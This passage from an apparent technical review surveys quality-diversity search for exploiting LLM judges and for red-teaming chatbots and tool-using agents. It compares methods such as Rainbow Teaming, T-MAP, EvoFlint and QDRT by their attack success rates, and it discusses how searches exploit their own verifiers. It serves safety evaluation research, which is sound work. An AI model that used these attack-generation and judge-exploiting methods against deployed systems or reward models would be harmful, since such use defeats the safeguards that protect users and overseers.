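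The false exploits would also survive most often where the judge is sound, so the map would show faults in regions where the judge works well. A real exploit with a larger gain can replace a false one, but in a cell without real exploits, only another false one can. MAP-Elites would also use the false exploits as parents, and offspring that inherit whatever caused the verifier's error could spread it to neighboring cells. Re-evaluating the elites helps correct lucky scores, but it would not remove errors that the verifier repeats.

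### How far to trust automatic labels

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, show how badly automatic labels can fail. They sent 1,836 reworded harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with the new wording. A majority vote of three safety classifiers flagged 312 cases. Three people reviewed each case and confirmed only 19 (6%).

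Many flagged rewordings no longer asked for anything harmful, so the model was right to answer. Only 28% had clearly kept the original intent, compared with 89% in a sample of 150 rewordings. Checking that sample would have given a developer good reason to trust the edits, but failed edits are more likely to be answered and therefore flagged. The classifiers also made mistakes, since the reviewers found that the model did not really comply in 94 of the 135 flagged cases that had kept the harmful intent or might have.

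An overall error rate would have hidden the problem. The models had refused the original request in about 3,400 of the tests, so even if all 293 unconfirmed flags were mistakes, the procedure was wrong in under 9% of those tests. But confirmed failures were so rare that unconfirmed flags outnumbered them 15 to 1. Repeating the tests didn't expose the problem either, because the classifiers again labeled about 80% of the new replies to flagged prompts as compliant.

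Flags from a less selective sample can be much more reliable. In a uniform sample of responses from *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people relabeled only about 11% of a judge's "unsafe" verdicts as safe. The judges and tasks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. Flags are also more reliable when failures are common. Human reviewers rated about 70 of 100 replies from Rainbow Teaming's archives unsafe. GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (83%).

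*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators on the same 1,040 chatbot replies to an attack. One researcher labeled all the replies by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. The table shows four of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Successes found, out of 48 | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
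| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation to 0.81 for GPT-4o when given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 replies, but the 112 they disagreed on contained 39 of the 48 successes, so high overall agreement came mostly from easy cases.

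An evaluator can also report the right success rate while flagging the wrong replies. One prompt had GPT-4o score harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, the same as the human labels, but agreement with those labels on individual replies was only 0.65 (kappa). Counting only scores of 5 gave a success rate of 1.3%. The choice of evaluator affected which chatbot looked safer. The HarmBench classifier flagged more replies from Llama 2 than from Llama 3, and OpenAI Moderation flagged more from Llama 3, although the human labels showed little difference.

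Both studies are about harmful replies, not undeserved scores, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge that is rarely wrong. If the judge is easy to fool, a larger share of the flags would be correct.

### Held-out verifiers, panels and human checks

A held-out verifier checks the archive only after the search has finished. If the search's own verifier confirms far more exploits than the held-out one, the search has probably exploited its verifier, as happened with Llama Guard and GPT-4. A developer who keeps adjusting the search until the held-out results improve is optimizing against the held-out verifier too.

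A held-out verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the judge, and choosing a model from another company doesn't ensure that. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how strongly judges' errors were correlated on RewardBench, a test with known preferred answers. The correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was 0.07 between a leading model and a small open model, but the small models were right only 66% of the time.

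Panels have the same weakness. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, the panel provides about as much evidence as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten small-model judges with a correlation of 0.206 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4. But more independent panels weren't always more accurate. Those three models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a panel of six leading and five small models, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, reached 91.5%.

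Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A search that rewards unanimous verdicts against the target judge would tend to collect items on which the whole panel is wrong.

Agreement within a panel also varies by type of task. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three judges to confirm failures by a small chatbot. They never disagreed on reasoning tasks but split on a third of instruction-following tasks. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of all tasks, yet kappa was slightly below zero because nearly every verdict was "fail". With so few passing verdicts, the study provides little evidence about whether the panel would pass a good answer. A developer testing a panel should therefore include answers known to be good.

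Human checks take less work on an archive than during a search, because the archive has at most one elite per cell. A person can read every elite on a 25-cell map. Estimating how often the verifier is wrong takes more work, and the developer needs a separate estimate for each important cell because error rates can differ. If a reviewer checks ten randomly chosen flagged candidates from a cell and confirms them all, the true share of false flags could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Checking 30 lowers that limit to about 10%, but requires 750 checks for the whole map.

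The reviewer should also read some candidates that the verifier rejected. Moshood and colleagues reviewed only flagged cases, so they couldn't count the failures their classifiers had missed. When a reviewer rejects an elite, the search may have already discarded a real exploit from the same cell because its gain was smaller. Storing several candidates per cell, as Extract-ME does, lets the reviewer recover some of these exploits.

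### Judgments of taste

Many judges score qualities such as tone, persuasiveness or harm, which have no reference answer. The panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench but only 71% on a set of human safety preferences. Some of this gap may come from disagreement among people rather than mistakes by the judges.

Disagreement can also come from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard 3 flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found that only 5 gave their own definition of what counts as harmful. They recommend that researchers state one. A developer can then test a judge against that definition, although someone with a different definition might reject the result.

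Some faults are still easy to establish. An essay judge should not change its score when someone puts three spaces between the words, whatever criteria it uses. Factual claims within a subjective task, such as the policy number in a polite refund reply, are also either right or wrong.

For the remaining cases, a developer can ask several people and count a failure only when a large majority disagrees with the judge. Suppose the judge prefers an edited reply and nine of ten raters prefer the original. If people were evenly divided, at least nine of ten would favor the original only about 1% of the time. On a map of 100 cells, that could still happen once by chance, so the developer should ask new raters about any cell that meets this threshold. If the raters split six to four, the developer has no good reason to record a failure.

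## Choosing the axes of the map

The descriptor determines which failures count as different, and therefore what coverage measures. Suppose two exploits of the refund judge cite different invented policy numbers, one in a short sentence and the other in a long paragraph. If the map's axis is length, they fill two cells, but if it is the kind of false claim, they fall in the same cell and the search keeps only the stronger one. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses QD search to find faults in trained control programs, treats fitness as how well a candidate solves a problem and the descriptor as how it solves it. For an exploit, "how" should mean the reason the judge made a mistake. Developers can't observe that reason, so they must choose measurable features that stand in for it.

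### Five kinds of axis

Hand-chosen categories are the easiest to read, but a fixed list of them has no cell for a failure that nobody thought of. The refund map used three types of edit, Shihab and Afrin use a 5 by 5 grid for process reward models, and several red-teaming systems (programs that search for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave) also start from fixed lists.

Axes that measure an amount, such as the number of words or citations added, need no labeling model because a program can count them exactly. The developer still has to decide where to set the boundaries between cells. Adding 100 words to a 20-word reply may change a verdict, while adding 100 to a 1,000-word reply probably won't.

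A language model can score features that are hard to count, such as how confident a reply sounds. The developer asks the model a yes-or-no question and uses the probability of "yes" as the position on the axis. Equal steps in that probability don't match equal changes in the text, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* made the cells narrower near the ends. One cell ran from 0.995 to 1 and another from 0.2 to 0.5.

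Text embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If the map's axes come from embeddings, the developer doesn't have to name any features, but the resulting regions may be hard to interpret. Distances between embeddings also reflect topic and phrasing, which may be unrelated to why the judge was wrong.

Finally, a program can form groups during the search. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, do this in ToxSearch-S, which looks for prompts that make a chatbot write toxic text. The program measures the distance between prompts $u$ and $v$ as

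$$d(u,v) = 0.7\cdot\frac{1-e_u\cdot e_v}{2} + 0.3\cdot\frac{\lVert s_u-s_v\rVert}{\sqrt{8}}$$

Here $e$ is a prompt's embedding and $s$ is a list of eight scores, such as toxicity, that a moderation service gives the chatbot's response. The most successful prompt in each group, or species, is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool, where new species can form.

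With these numbers, the species depends mostly on the prompt's meaning. If two prompts have the same embedding, their responses' scores would have to differ by about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the distance to exceed 0.25. Two different mechanisms used on the same subject would therefore usually share a species.

ToxSearch-S formed 12 to 28 species in each of five runs. Species leaders were about 1.9 times as far apart as prompts within a species, but some separation is inevitable because the program groups prompts using a similar distance measure. Peak toxicity was 0.73, compared with 0.47 without species.

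That advantage did not appear in a follow-up with seven runs of 1,000 evaluations. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, found no significant difference in peak toxicity among ToxSearch-S, its counterpart without species, and RainbowPlus, which uses a fixed grid. Which search looked more diverse depended on the measure. RainbowPlus's 50 most toxic prompts were farther apart on average, but those from ToxSearch-S formed more separate clusters. With the same number of evaluations, running four parallel processes instead of one produced more species but no reliable gain in toxicity, so the number of species should not be taken as the number of failure modes.

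### When a language model supplies both fitness and descriptor

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes QDAIF, a version of MAP-Elites in which language models write and judge the candidates. In one task, a model wrote short stories about a spy and a politician. A second model judged whether each story was a good one on that topic, which set its fitness, and whether it was closer to romance or horror, which set its position among 20 cells. After 2,000 rounds, QDAIF had a higher QD-score than four simpler methods, but the scores were computed by the same model that QDAIF had optimized against.

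The researchers therefore had six people rate a sample of texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text, gave it a quality score from 1 to 5, and chose one of three labels, such as romance, horror or neither. The model's label matched a person's 73% of the time, as often as the two people matched each other. When the two people agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time, and when they agreed on a label other than "neither", it matched them 95% of the time. These results support using a language model to sort texts into broad categories, but they don't show that it can distinguish 20 degrees of horror, because the researchers merged the 20 cells into three for this comparison.

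Human ratings generally rose with the model's fitness score, but not between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that in this range the search had found phrasings that the model overrated.

QDAIF's lead also mostly disappeared when people rated the texts. A QD-score based on people's labels and ratings was 0.772 for QDAIF and 0.767 for a method that reused one prompt with fixed examples. The other three methods scored between 0.61 and 0.70. This comparison used only five texts from each run, so it couldn't reflect how many of the 20 cells each method had filled and may understate QDAIF's advantage.

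Human quality ratings were lower in all four versions of the search that used embeddings for both fitness and descriptor. The top-scoring texts had become very similar to the query sentence that defined a good answer.

### Mapping a judge with a similar model

Labeling a judge's failures is harder than labeling stories, because the labeling model may make the same mistakes as the target judge. Suppose 100 replies cite invented policy numbers, 30 of them fool the judge, and the labeling model fails to recognize ten of the 100 as false claims. If those ten are random, about three of the 30 exploits end up in the wrong cell. If they are all among the 30, ten exploits do, and the map understates the fault that the two models share. If the labeling model is also the verifier, those ten exploits may be left off the map entirely, because it doesn't detect the false claims.

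Models do share errors in this way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Shared errors can also cluster in one category. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong were answers of "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. On a map with that label as an axis, one cell would contain many exploits that belong in other cells.

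Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes. A developer could label a few dozen exploits by hand and check the model's labels against them, category by category. It also helps to use a program instead of a labeling model where possible, for instance to look up whether a policy number exists.

### Different wording or a different mechanism

*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* notes that QD search measures diversity between descriptors, not between the solutions themselves. A descriptor based on wording would treat "Under policy 4471" and "as section 9 of our terms provides" as different exploits because they share almost no words, even though both work on a judge that never checks references.

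*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with correct solutions to mathematics problems. Lee, Kim and colleagues count two solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. People compared 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80% of them. Two standard measures, based on shared word pairs and on embeddings, were often wrong. Light rewording, such as changing $y = mx + b$ to $mx - y + b = 0$, could put two solutions with the same approach farther apart than two with different approaches.

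Given detailed criteria, the language model GPT-5.2 did much better, matching the final human labels on 85% of pairs. Lee and colleagues then tested whether such a model could also serve as a training reward.

A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained to solve mathematics problems, with a bonus for variety. A larger Qwen model sorted the correct answers to each problem into approaches, and each answer in a group of $n$ earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eight correct answers earn 2.8 in total if they all use one approach, and 5.7 if they are split evenly among four. Two other versions of the bonus used slightly different formulas. GPT-5.2 was not used in training. The table shows the average number of approaches each judge found in 16 correct answers.

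| Model | Qwen judge, used in training | GPT-5.2, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Trained without a bonus | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed version of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of $1/n$ | 1.71 | 1.49 |

Neither judge found more variety than before training. With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus, variety fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. Compared with training without a bonus, the Qwen judge's count rose slightly for two of the three bonuses, while GPT-5.2's fell for all three. The rises are small enough to be chance, but the falls, of about 0.3 to 0.4, are less likely to be, since three training runs without a bonus had a standard deviation of only 0.09 on GPT-5.2's count. The small model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge counted as different.

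MAP-Elites rewards variety less directly, but it can also exploit its labeling model's mistakes, as the mislabeled programming puzzles in ACES showed. A developer can check for this by having a different model or a person relabel the archive after the search.

### Twenty exploits on two maps

Suppose the refund judge now has to pick the better of two replies. Only the better reply states the correct refund, and the judge picks it at first. An exploit is an edit to the worse reply that makes the judge pick it, although the amount is still wrong. The descriptor has to describe the pair, so length now means the worse reply's length relative to the better one's. The order in which the judge sees the replies can also be an axis.

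A search finds 20 exploits. Fourteen cite an invented policy number, and six promise a callback that the company doesn't offer. The first map arranges all 20 by length and tone.

| Length of the worse reply | Plain | Apologetic | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| About the same | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Up to twice as long | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| More than twice as long | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The second map arranges the same exploits by trick and order.

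| Trick | Worse reply first | Worse reply second |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy number | 9 | 5 |
| False promise of a callback | 6 | 0 |
| Restated complaint | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0 | 0 |
| Headings and bold text | 0 | 0 |
| Claim that most customers agree | 0 | 0 |

Exploit coverage is 10 of 12 cells (83%) on the first map and 3 of 12 (25%) on the second. If the developer drops the order axis from the second map, coverage becomes 2 of 6 (33%). None of these figures measures the share of the judge's faults that the search has found.

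The axes also affect which exploits the archive keeps. On the first map, every callback exploit could share a cell with a stronger policy-number exploit. The archive would then hold ten versions of one fault and no callback exploits. On the second map, the callback exploits have their own cell.

*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), a review of the field, says researchers can divide a map "arbitrarily" to compute coverage. An arbitrary division is acceptable for comparing two searches on the same map, provided the developer chooses the map before seeing the results.

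### Axes based on causes

Axes are more useful when they correspond to the causes of a judge's failures. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 biases into four groups by cause: surface features of a reply, the context around it, the order of the replies, and cues about gender or race. The paper distinguishes these biases from judgment errors, in which the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess the content, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36.

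For the pairwise refund judge, a developer could start with five axes. With two values each, they give 32 cells.

| Axis | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Plain text | Headings, lists or bold text |
| Claimed authority | None | Cites a policy, expert or source |
| Length | Up to 1.2 times the better reply | Longer |
| Missing content | Covers the whole request | Leaves something out |
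| Order | Works in both orders | Works in only one |

A judge that overlooks missing content may be making an error rather than showing a bias, but this failure belongs on the map because a model in training can exploit either.

Zhou and colleagues tested four of these causes separately. For each surface feature, they had a model rewrite the worse reply to add the feature and the better one to remove it. To test order, they swapped the replies. The table shows the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The judges are older models, so the differences between them matter more than the exact rates.

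| Judge | Length | Authority | Formatting | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 45.8% |

An axis that matters for one judge may matter little for another. *Judging the Judges* (2026), for example, found that the preference for long answers varied between model families. Some changes in a judge's verdicts may also reflect instability rather than bias. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right.

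### Overlapping axes and impossible cells

The causes of a judge's errors can be hard to separate. The authority test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented citations, institutions and jargon to wrong answers, which probably also makes them longer. Zhou and colleagues tried to control for length by excluding pairs in which the worse reply was more than twice as long as the better one, but they did this before the rewriting, which could make the worse reply even longer.

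A developer can test whether the authority and length axes overlap by replacing the citation with neutral filler of the same length. If the judge picks the worse reply in 10% of pairs without an edit, in 30% with a 40-word citation, and in 28% with 40 words of filler, the citation itself accounts for only about 2 points of the 20-point increase. Most exploits in the authority cells would then be length exploits, and the developer should compare replies of equal length or merge the two axes.

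The developer should remove cells that can't be filled before the search. For example, a reward model scores each reply separately, so the order of the replies can't affect its scores, and the 16 cells for exploits that work in only one order will stay empty. For similar reasons, Zhou and colleagues did not apply three of their 12 bias tests to reward models. If a search finds exploits in 12 cells, it covers 38% of all 32 cells but 75% of the 16 that can be filled.

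Other cells are possible but hard to reach. In another QDAIF experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems for a map of five genres and five tones. The search left some cells empty, including ones for limericks, and the researchers fixed this by having the program request a particular genre and tone. A developer can likewise ask a model or a person to write a reply that belongs in an empty cell. If they succeed, the cell is possible, even if the judge handles that reply correctly. In the poetry experiment, requesting new poems with randomly chosen genres and tones did about as well as the guided search, so direct requests are a strong baseline when a developer can describe every cell in words.

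The five proposed axes also leave out a serious cause of error, a statement of the writer's race, so the map wouldn't separate this fault from others. When Zhou and colleagues added such a statement to the better reply, one reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B reversed 55% of its correct verdicts. A developer who discovers such a gap can add an axis without starting again. When the QDAIF researchers added a second axis halfway through a search, the final QD-score came close to that of a search that had used both axes from the start.

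## Diversity-driven red teaming of language models

Most evidence on quality-diversity search with language models comes from red teaming, where the target is a chatbot. A judge only scores how harmful each reply is, so the results are indirect evidence about searching for a judge's own failures. They can still show whether an archive helps a search through text, and whether a search with an archive beats strong attacks without one.

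A judge's failures can be easier to search for than a chatbot's, but harder to recognize. A safety-trained chatbot refuses most harmful requests, so the search may have no partial success to build on. A judge with a numerical scale gives even a bad answer a score that the search can try to raise. However, a reader can often tell that a chatbot's reply is harmful just by reading it, while telling that a judge's score is undeserved requires working out what the answer deserved.

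### Rewriting stored prompts

Most later systems build on Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024), which uses a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role play. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt at random and separately picks a target cell, favoring cells whose prompts are still weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target category, then the target style. If the new prompt differs enough from the stored prompt, the program sends it to the chatbot, and a judge compares the reply with the reply to the prompt already in the target cell.

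Standard MAP-Elites measures each new candidate to determine its cell, but Rainbow Teaming assumes that each prompt fits the cell it was written for. This avoids the errors of a labeling model, but a prompt can end up in the wrong cell when the rewriting model doesn't follow the request. In the refund example, the search might request a false promise of a callback and get a vague apology, which the archive would then record as a test of false callback promises.

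After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classed about 92% of the archived prompts as successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran two simpler versions of the search against Llama 2 7B for the same number of rounds. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells, which amounts to running a hundred separate hill-climbers. The full search had a higher success rate than either, averaged over three runs. Prompts from one cell therefore helped the search succeed in others, as expected from the stepping-stone argument.

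*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed each cell to store every prompt with a harm score above 0.6, so a polished version of an old attack can't replace a cruder new one. The harm score is a safety classifier's estimated probability that the reply is unsafe. Scoring a new candidate takes one evaluation, while comparing it with every prompt in a cell of a hundred would take a hundred.

Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts on average and Rainbow Teaming collected 100. The gap is mostly due to storage, because Rainbow Teaming can hold at most 100 prompts. The two had similar diversity scores, but Dang and colleagues computed these from one prompt per cell, so the scores don't measure how varied all 10,418 prompts were.

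When only the best prompt in each cell was counted, RainbowPlus succeeded 95.6% of the time on one dataset, against 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. Both ran for 1,000 rounds, but RainbowPlus wrote up to 20 candidates per round, so the two may not have used the same number of queries. RainbowPlus also used a classifier's score as its fitness, and an early version of Rainbow Teaming had exploited that kind of score. The classifier that measured final success was a larger model from the same family and may have made some of the same mistakes.

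### Learning from failed attempts

*T-MAP* (2026) attacks agents, models that use tools such as email or a file system. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful action. The archive stores each prompt with a record of the agent's tool calls. Before each rewrite, a language model reads these records and explains why the parent prompt worked and why the prompt in the target cell fell short. The search also tallies which tool calls have worked one after another.

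The main experiment tested GPT-5-mini in five tool environments, each with 64 cells and 300 attack prompts per method. The table shows the average share of cells that ended with a successful attack and the number of distinct successful tool sequences.

| Method | Uses other cells | Uses tool records | Successful cells | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts each time | No | No | 10.0% | 6.0 |
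| Refinement within a cell | No | Yes | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Search modeled on Rainbow Teaming | Yes | No | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | Yes | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8 |

The search modeled on Rainbow Teaming did twice as well as refinement within a cell, although it had less information about why attacks failed. But refinement did better with the email tools (15.6% against 10.9%) and the web browser (7.8% against 3.1%).

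T-MAP's 57.8% corresponds to about 37 of the 64 cells, but the search found only about 22 distinct successful action sequences, so some cells must have held the same sequence under a different category or style. The methods had equal numbers of attack prompts but not equal total computation, because T-MAP made extra model calls to analyze the records. The judge's success levels correlated well with those assigned by people (0.83) on a sample of 96 attacks.

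A search for a judge's failures could use similar feedback, since many prompted judges explain their verdicts. BiasScope already uses such explanations to propose new biases, but it doesn't keep an archive.

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) searches for attacks that take several turns of conversation. Each candidate is a plan with a series of phases, and an attacking model improvises the wording. The grid has only one axis, with six risk categories. Instead of a second axis, the method uses novelty search with local competition within each category, and it finds each plan's nearest neighbors by comparing embeddings of the plans' descriptions. A near-copy of a strong plan can therefore lose its place to a weaker plan that is unlike the others.

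In a map of a judge's failures, this would let one cell for false claims hold several kinds that nobody had listed in advance. But the embeddings could still treat two wordings of the same trick as different.

EvoFlint's fitness combines how often a plan succeeds with how harmful the chatbot's worst reply was across all trials. A plan that gets partial compliance before a refusal therefore ranks above one that the chatbot refuses at every turn.

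Across four chatbots, EvoFlint succeeded on 72.1% of 159 harmful test requests on average. The best competing attack, X-Teaming, which makes a new plan for each request, succeeded on 44.0%. The gap was widest on GPT-5.4, at 59.7% against 17.4%. But Qiao and colleagues ran each competitor with its default settings, not with an equal budget. EvoFlint's settings imply about 1,350 conversations per chatbot for the search alone (six categories × five generations × 15 plans × three trials). On Claude Sonnet 4.6, X-Teaming had finished only 94 of the 159 requests by the cutoff. Qiao and colleagues also didn't test EvoFlint without the archive, so the archive's contribution is unknown.

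EvoFlint's results by category are useful to a developer because they show differences that the overall success rate doesn't. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, EvoFlint succeeded on 35.8% of requests overall, but on 91% of the cybercrime requests and none of the chemical and biological ones. This breakdown doesn't require quality-diversity search, because a developer can sort any attack's results by category.

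### Rewarding novelty without an archive

Another approach is to train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with the harmfulness of the chatbot's reply as the reward. Such attackers tend to repeat a few prompts that work. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds terms to the reward to prevent this. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker maximizes the average of

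$$R(y) - \beta D_{KL} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's prompt, $y$ is the chatbot's reply and $R(y)$ is its harm score. The second term keeps the attacker's writing close to that of the model it started from. The third rewards the attacker for spreading its probability $\pi$ over many prompts instead of a few. Each $B_i$ measures the prompt's novelty in a different way, and $\lambda_i$ sets the weight of that measure.

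The developer has to decide how much weight to give novelty relative to harm. Suppose one prompt has a harm score of 0.9 and a novelty score of 0.1, and another has 0.5 and 0.6. If novelty has a weight of 1, the second prompt scores higher, 1.1 to 1.0. If the weight is 0.5, the first scores higher, 0.95 to 0.80. An archive doesn't need this weight, because it keeps both prompts if they belong in different cells. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reduces the conflict by dropping the requirement that the attacker maximize harm, which leaves it more room to pursue novelty.

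*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) groups curiosity rewards with Rainbow Teaming as methods that reward diversity directly, but these methods can reward quite different kinds of diversity. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares its own attacker with RFT, a basic reinforcement learning attacker, and CALM, which adds a bonus for exploration. Higher numbers in the table mean more variety.

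| Attacker | Variety of wording | Variety of topic |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| CALM | 20.9 | 1.1 |
| RedTopic | 21.9 | 13.9 |

CALM's prompts varied almost as much in wording as RedTopic's, but most were about assassins. Most of RFT's prompts were about hackers. RedTopic's lead in topic variety is expected, because its reward includes that measure. CALM's result shows that an exploration bonus can increase variety of wording without increasing variety of topic.

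### An archive for training attackers

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined reinforcement learning with an archive. Their system, QDRT, uses 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, which make 154 cells. At each step, the program names a category $c$ and a style $s$, and the attacker writes a prompt $x$ to fit them. The reward for the chatbot's reply $y$ is

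$$r(c,s,x) = p(c\mid x,y)\; p(s\mid x)\; r(x,y)$$

The first two factors are the probabilities that the prompt's category and style match the request, and the last is the probability that the reply is unsafe. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is their product, 0.36. The reward is therefore low when the prompt belongs in a different cell, even if the reply is very harmful.

About half of the training steps use prompts stored in the archive instead of new ones. Each cell stores many prompts and drops the least harmful one when it is full. Four attackers split the styles, and every 400 steps the program reassigns the styles according to which ones each attacker produces most often.

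Wang and colleagues gave each method the same number of evaluations and repeated the main comparisons five times. The table shows coverage and QD-score for three chatbots.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%; 32.1 | 66%; 53.2 | 46%; 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning for harm only | 58%; 64.2 | 58%; 63.9 | 68%; 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74%; 80.2 | 75%; 77.0 | 80%; 101.3 |
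| Fine-tuning with named cells | 75%; 64.0 | 83%; 66.3 | 82%; 101.1 |
| QDRT | 96%; 102.2 | 98%; 93.9 | 98%; 130.2 |

GFlowNets, the strongest earlier method, trains an attacker to produce prompts with probability proportional to their reward, so it doesn't concentrate on the single best one. QDRT's QD-score was 26% higher than GFlowNets' on average, and its coverage was 28% higher.

Much of this gain may come from telling the attacker which cell to target. An attacker fine-tuned to write prompts for a named cell, with no reinforcement learning, covered as much of the map as GFlowNets. QDRT's reward also depended on matching the categories and styles that defined the map, while the GFlowNets reward did not. The archive did help in tests on smaller chatbots, where adding it to a group of attackers raised both coverage and QD-score. Naming the cells raised both further.

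QDRT's lead didn't depend on which model labeled the styles. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel them, QDRT's QD-score was still 25% to 34% higher than that of GFlowNets. But the harm scores came from Llama Guard 3, the same classifier that supplied the reward, so the test couldn't detect replies that Llama Guard 3 wrongly classified as harmful.

Rainbow Teaming, which uses an archive, had a lower QD-score on all three chatbots than both reinforcement learning methods without one. A search with an archive can therefore score lower than a well-trained attacker without one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the archive, though, because Rainbow Teaming started from weaker prompts and had no trained attacker.

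### Manifold of Failure

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared MAP-Elites with several established attacks. One axis of its map measures how indirect a prompt's request is, from a plain question to a metaphor. The other measures how much authority the writer claims, from none to an administrator's. Each axis has 25 divisions, giving 625 cells.

The search starts from 100 prompts and runs for 15,000 rounds. Half of the rewrites move a prompt along one of the axes, and the rest make other changes, such as paraphrasing the prompt or combining it with another. GPT-5-Mini places each prompt on the map. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the reply for ten kinds of harm, and the highest score is the fitness. A cell counts as severe if its fitness is above 0.5.

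Every method had 15,000 queries. GCG uses the chatbot's gradients to optimize text added to a prompt. PAIR has a language model revise a prompt after seeing each reply, and TAP explores a tree of such revisions and drops weak branches. The table shows coverage and the number of severe cells.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 5.3%; 30 | 0.8%; 3 | 9.0%; 0 |
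| GCG | 7.2%; 173 | 34.7%; 0 | Not run |
| TAP | 41.8%; 255 | 25.6%; 68 | 30.1%; 0 |
| PAIR | 61.4%; 291 | 63.2%; 73 | 58.6%; 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0%; 370 | 36.3%; 146 | 72.3%; 0 |

On Llama 3 8B, MAP-Elites filled only ten more cells than PAIR but found 79 additional severe cells. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells, but MAP-Elites found twice as many severe ones. A developer looking for failures should care more about the severe cells. On GPT-5-Mini, no method found any severe cells.

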